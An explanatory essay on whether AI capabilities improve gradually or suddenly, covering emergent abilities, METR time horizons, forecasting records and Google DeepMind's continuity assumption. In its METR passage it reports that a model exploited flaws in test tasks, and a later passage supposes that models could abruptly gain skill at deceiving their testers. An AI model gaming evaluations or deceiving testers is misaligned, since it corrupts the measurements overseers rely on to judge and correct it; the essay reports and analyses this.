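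Two smooth trends don't show that AI always improves gradually, and the board game Go is a likely exception. In his summary of the takeoff debate for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that DeepMind's AlphaGo was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. Christiano attributed this to a lack of interest, saying that too few people had cared enough about the problem to make the smaller improvements that would have come before AlphaGo.

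### How steady improvement turns into sudden success

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. But most people want a model to complete tasks, which often have many steps that must all go right.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If its success rate per step rises to 95%, its chance becomes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

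| Success rate per step | Chance of completing ten steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |

When the model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, an improvement of less than a fifth, its success rate on the whole task rises more than fivefold. The last column shows that each time the model's error rate halves, the length of task it can complete roughly doubles, so a steady percentage fall in errors produces exponential growth in task length. The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the model never corrects itself. A model will do better than this if it corrects its mistakes, and worse if early mistakes make later ones more likely.

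People who follow AI disagree about which of these curves matters. In the comments on Alexander's summary, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models, including GPT-3 in 2020, had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better. The writer Gwern answered that no one could have known from a score of 0.80 that the model would be useful, when a model at 0.90 was largely useless. Alexander extended the trend line and expected a score of 0.62 in about 2027, but had no idea whether a model with that score could invent superweapons.

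Yudkowsky asked what it means to expect gradual progress if nobody knows how the smooth measures relate to the abilities people care about. Christiano replied that he was happy to predict those abilities directly, measured by jobs done, money earned or scores on practical tests. This is a fair answer because it makes his view testable. It also means that a smooth fall in prediction error supports his view only if the practical measures are smooth too.

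### Whether emergent abilities are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models could do something smaller ones could not do at all. It called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from small models. For example, GPT-3 models scored almost nothing on three-digit sums until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Google's LaMDA models had to reach 68 billion.

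Their best example is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested a different one. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with broadly the same design, which showed that GPT-3's developers had been wrong to blame the design.

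A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first, and the other only if its answer matches the correct text exactly. Scoring a five-digit answer by exact match is like scoring the ten-step task above, with each digit as a step.

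When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many digits GPT-3 got wrong, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also gave the models many more questions and found that even the small ones sometimes answered correctly. Short tests had not shown this because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will score zero on a hundred-question test about 90% of the time.

This explains much of the suddenness, but the suddenness still matters in practice, since a bank has little use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improved in small models while their scores stayed flat, but they objected that this did not help predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

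Researchers later found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on multiple-choice tests stays flat until a model's loss falls below a certain level and then improves, even when the score gives credit for the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that whether a model learns a skill depends partly on luck. They trained hundreds of small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had practised. Models of the same size differed only in the random numbers from which training started, yet they fell into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose gradually with model size. The two groups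 also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them.

Suppose that 30% of training runs learn a skill at one model size and 60% at the next size up. A company that trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the skill appear suddenly and a 12% chance of seeing it disappear. Because the company sees only one run at each size, a gradual rise in the odds can look like a sudden change.

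*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds a likely mechanism. Some skills appear abruptly and at unpredictable moments during training, when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task. The largest model tested had 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading models. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of models at that leading scale to see how often luck matters.

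Individual skills can improve suddenly while overall progress stays smooth. If a thousand skills each appear abruptly but at different times, their average rises steadily. Forecasters can therefore use the average to predict with some confidence how capable models will be next year, but not whether they will have a particular worrying skill.

### Whether the trends have bent

The most widely discussed average comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR records how long people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The last column of the ten-step table lists time horizons in hours of human work.

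In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) compared the pace of progress that year with the pace in earlier years. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

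| Period | Time horizon doubles every | Multiplied in a year by |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3 |
| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 |
| 2025, to August (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 |
| Latest figure, November 2026 (Faisal) | about 110 days | 10 |

The trend has accelerated, but without a discontinuity as defined for older technologies. At the start of 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. In less than a year, the longest measured time horizon doubled three times, to about a working week. At the old rate, this would have taken about 19 months, so AI is only months ahead of its old trend.

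A sudden jump in time horizons equal to ten years of progress would be almost impossible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a long-run doubling time of about 196 days, or more than 18 doublings in a decade, which multiplies the time horizon by about 400,000. Such a jump would take a model from five-hour tasks to tasks that take one person a thousand years of full-time work. When a technology is already improving this fast, the absence of a ten-year jump gives very little reassurance that its effects will arrive gradually.

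The individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." One reason is a shortage of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some tasks, and its horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 if it excludes them, and more than 270 if it counts them as successes.

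The doubling time is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post, reworks the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Consistent errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that applies equally to all tasks shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

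Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor may also not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that tasks longer than this get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models covered the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the progress in those years was less impressive than it looked. But this cannot explain why progress has been even faster since.

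Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025, the group found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. Because the index has no natural unit, its acceleration is weaker evidence than the acceleration in task length, but both began at roughly the same time.

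The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch's hardest mathematics test, was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025 and 31% in January 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Scores on a test with a fixed top mark barely move while every problem is too hard, then rise quickly, then level off near the maximum. These scores show that models improved enormously in 14 months, but not whether they improved faster than in the previous 14 months, when nearly all of them scored close to zero.

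In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of AI. A famous open problem is the most extreme kind of pass-or-fail test, because partial progress counts for little until someone finishes the proof. The result shows that AI can contribute to mathematics of the highest difficulty, but it gives little indication of whether the underlying ability jumped in November or had been growing for years.

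### Where the models still fall short

In the same month as the Riemann proof, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models had done any task from Epoch's own work to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index, but when staff graded their work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

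METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers now train models largely by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

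These results are strong evidence against reading a week-long time horizon as meaning that AI can replace an employee for a week. They are weaker evidence about the next few years. "None on any task" is a pass-or-fail score, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks without passing any task. If its marks keep rising a little each year, the number of tasks it passes could stay near zero and then climb quickly, as in the ten-step example. The marks could also stall, because the last 18% may require judgement that current training does not teach. Neither Epoch nor METR has yet repeated these tests for long enough to show a trend.

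### How the forecasters did

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a question about the near future that they disagreed about. In early 2022 they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it, each solving five of the six problems.

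Yudkowsky had given the right answer at least twice as much probability. If the question were a fair test of the two men's views, someone who had thought those views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, but the question was only loosely connected to them. Alexander wrote that he had not traced the bet's connection to the wider dispute, and advised readers to move "a little" towards Yudkowsky if AI won.

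Both men underestimated the speed of progress, but AI's path to the gold medal looks more like the gradual improvement Christiano described. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, and had needed up to three days for some problems.

Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, which began in 2008, contains more claims that can now be checked. Hanson thought AI was slightly more likely to come first from scanned human brains running on computers than from programs people wrote. He also saw promise in Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky correctly disagreed on both points.

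Hanson better predicted how AI would improve. He expected different designs to converge, so that one team's advances would help the others, and progress to come mostly from using old methods with more computing power. Most leading systems now share one basic design, and AlexNet was a fairly old kind of network running on fast graphics chips. Yudkowsky guessed that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. He can still argue that researchers use so much hardware because they haven't found a better method, but nobody can test that claim until someone finds one.

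Hanson's successes bear more directly on sudden change. If advances spread easily and need huge amounts of hardware, a single project is less likely to suddenly pull far ahead of the others. But his successes do not show that AI as a whole will advance slowly, and Hanson expected an economy with machine intelligence to grow extremely fast.

More recent forecasts have been both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt had seen good arguments that models might manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but the best models that month could only do tasks of a little over two hours. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, described the opposite mistake. The old trend implied a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and within a month or so the researcher's forecasts already looked much too cautious. Even people who study AI professionally have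 trouble predicting it a year ahead, although the trend they rely on has continued through every surprise.

### Google DeepMind's argument for continuity

Some companies base their safety plans on the assumption that AI will not improve in sudden leaps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work, and the plan covers systems as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of that work. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not leap ahead when computing power and research effort rise gradually. If so, engineers can test safety methods on each generation of models and find the faults before the next one.

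The lead author, Rohin Shah, had earlier reviewed Sempere's list of technological jumps, and the argument is similar. Large jumps are rare in fields where many people already work hard to improve performance, and few fields now receive more effort than AI. The record since 2012 supports him. Neither AlexNet nor the chess programs jumped ahead by ten years of progress, and time horizons have risen through a long series of models from competing companies.

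The assumption is weaker than it may seem, because Shah and colleagues explicitly place no limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time. Suppose every tenfold increase in inputs brings the same gain in ability, and people take two years to achieve each one. If AI systems then do most of the research and increase inputs tenfold in two months, the same gain takes two months. Ability is an equally smooth function of inputs in both cases, but in the second, engineers have a twelfth of the time to find faults.

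Google DeepMind considers such a feedback loop plausible, and there are signs of a weak one. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that suggested AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

The argument also covers only what people are trying to improve. Companies work hard on programming and mathematics, so they rarely miss easy gains there, but no company is trying to make its models better at deceiving the people who test them. Christiano responded to the example of chimpanzees and humans by arguing that abilities that aren't selected for can change abruptly. The same reasoning implies that an unwanted ability could appear in AI with little warning. The experiments on emergent skills make this more plausible, since individual skills sometimes appeared abruptly while average performance rose smoothly.

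Engineers can still reasonably assume, as a working assumption, that AI's general ability will improve smoothly, because assuming sudden jumps would give them almost nothing to test. But this is a poor basis for confidence about how any one dangerous skill will develop.

### From 2028 to the next century

Forecasts of when AI will match people now range from the next few years to the next century. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a November 2026 report on Digg. By "minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. He had already named 2028 as his average estimate in 2011. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human mental abilities within two or three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026.

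The longer forecasts mostly concern something more demanding. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date moved to 2116, even though an occupation is just a collection of tasks. A survey a year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060, and the researchers in the 2023 survey answered before almost all the results described above, so a new survey would probably give earlier dates.

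| Forecast | Date | Years left before 2050 | What it implies for the claim about 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI (65%) | before 2028 | 22 or more | Probably false, unless people adopt AI very slowly |
| Hassabis, full human range | late 2028 to late 2029 | about 21 | The same, with a more capable system |
| Researchers in 2023, every task (50%) | 2047 | 3 | Uncertain, since weaker AI would already have changed much |
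| Researchers in 2023, every occupation (50%) | 2116 | none | Could easily be true |

Even the earliest dates do not settle the claim, because organisations could take decades to adapt to AGI. American factories had electric motors for about 36 years before productivity surged, which is longer than Legg's forecast leaves. If AGI arrived in 2027 and most organisations were still adapting to it in 2050, daily life would be fairly familiar despite the astonishing machine. The later dates do not settle the claim either, because AI that falls short of people at some tasks could still transform medicine, science or war.

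AI is an awkward example for both sides of an argument about foresight. In October 1950, the same year Waldemar Kaempffert imagined a suburb with no home computers, the mathematician Alan Turing published a paper on whether machines could think. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer from a person after five minutes of typed conversation. His date was about two decades too early, but a reader of his paper would have recognised a chatbot at once. Turing also expected machines eventually to compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and suggested starting with chess, but he did not try to describe how people would live afterwards.
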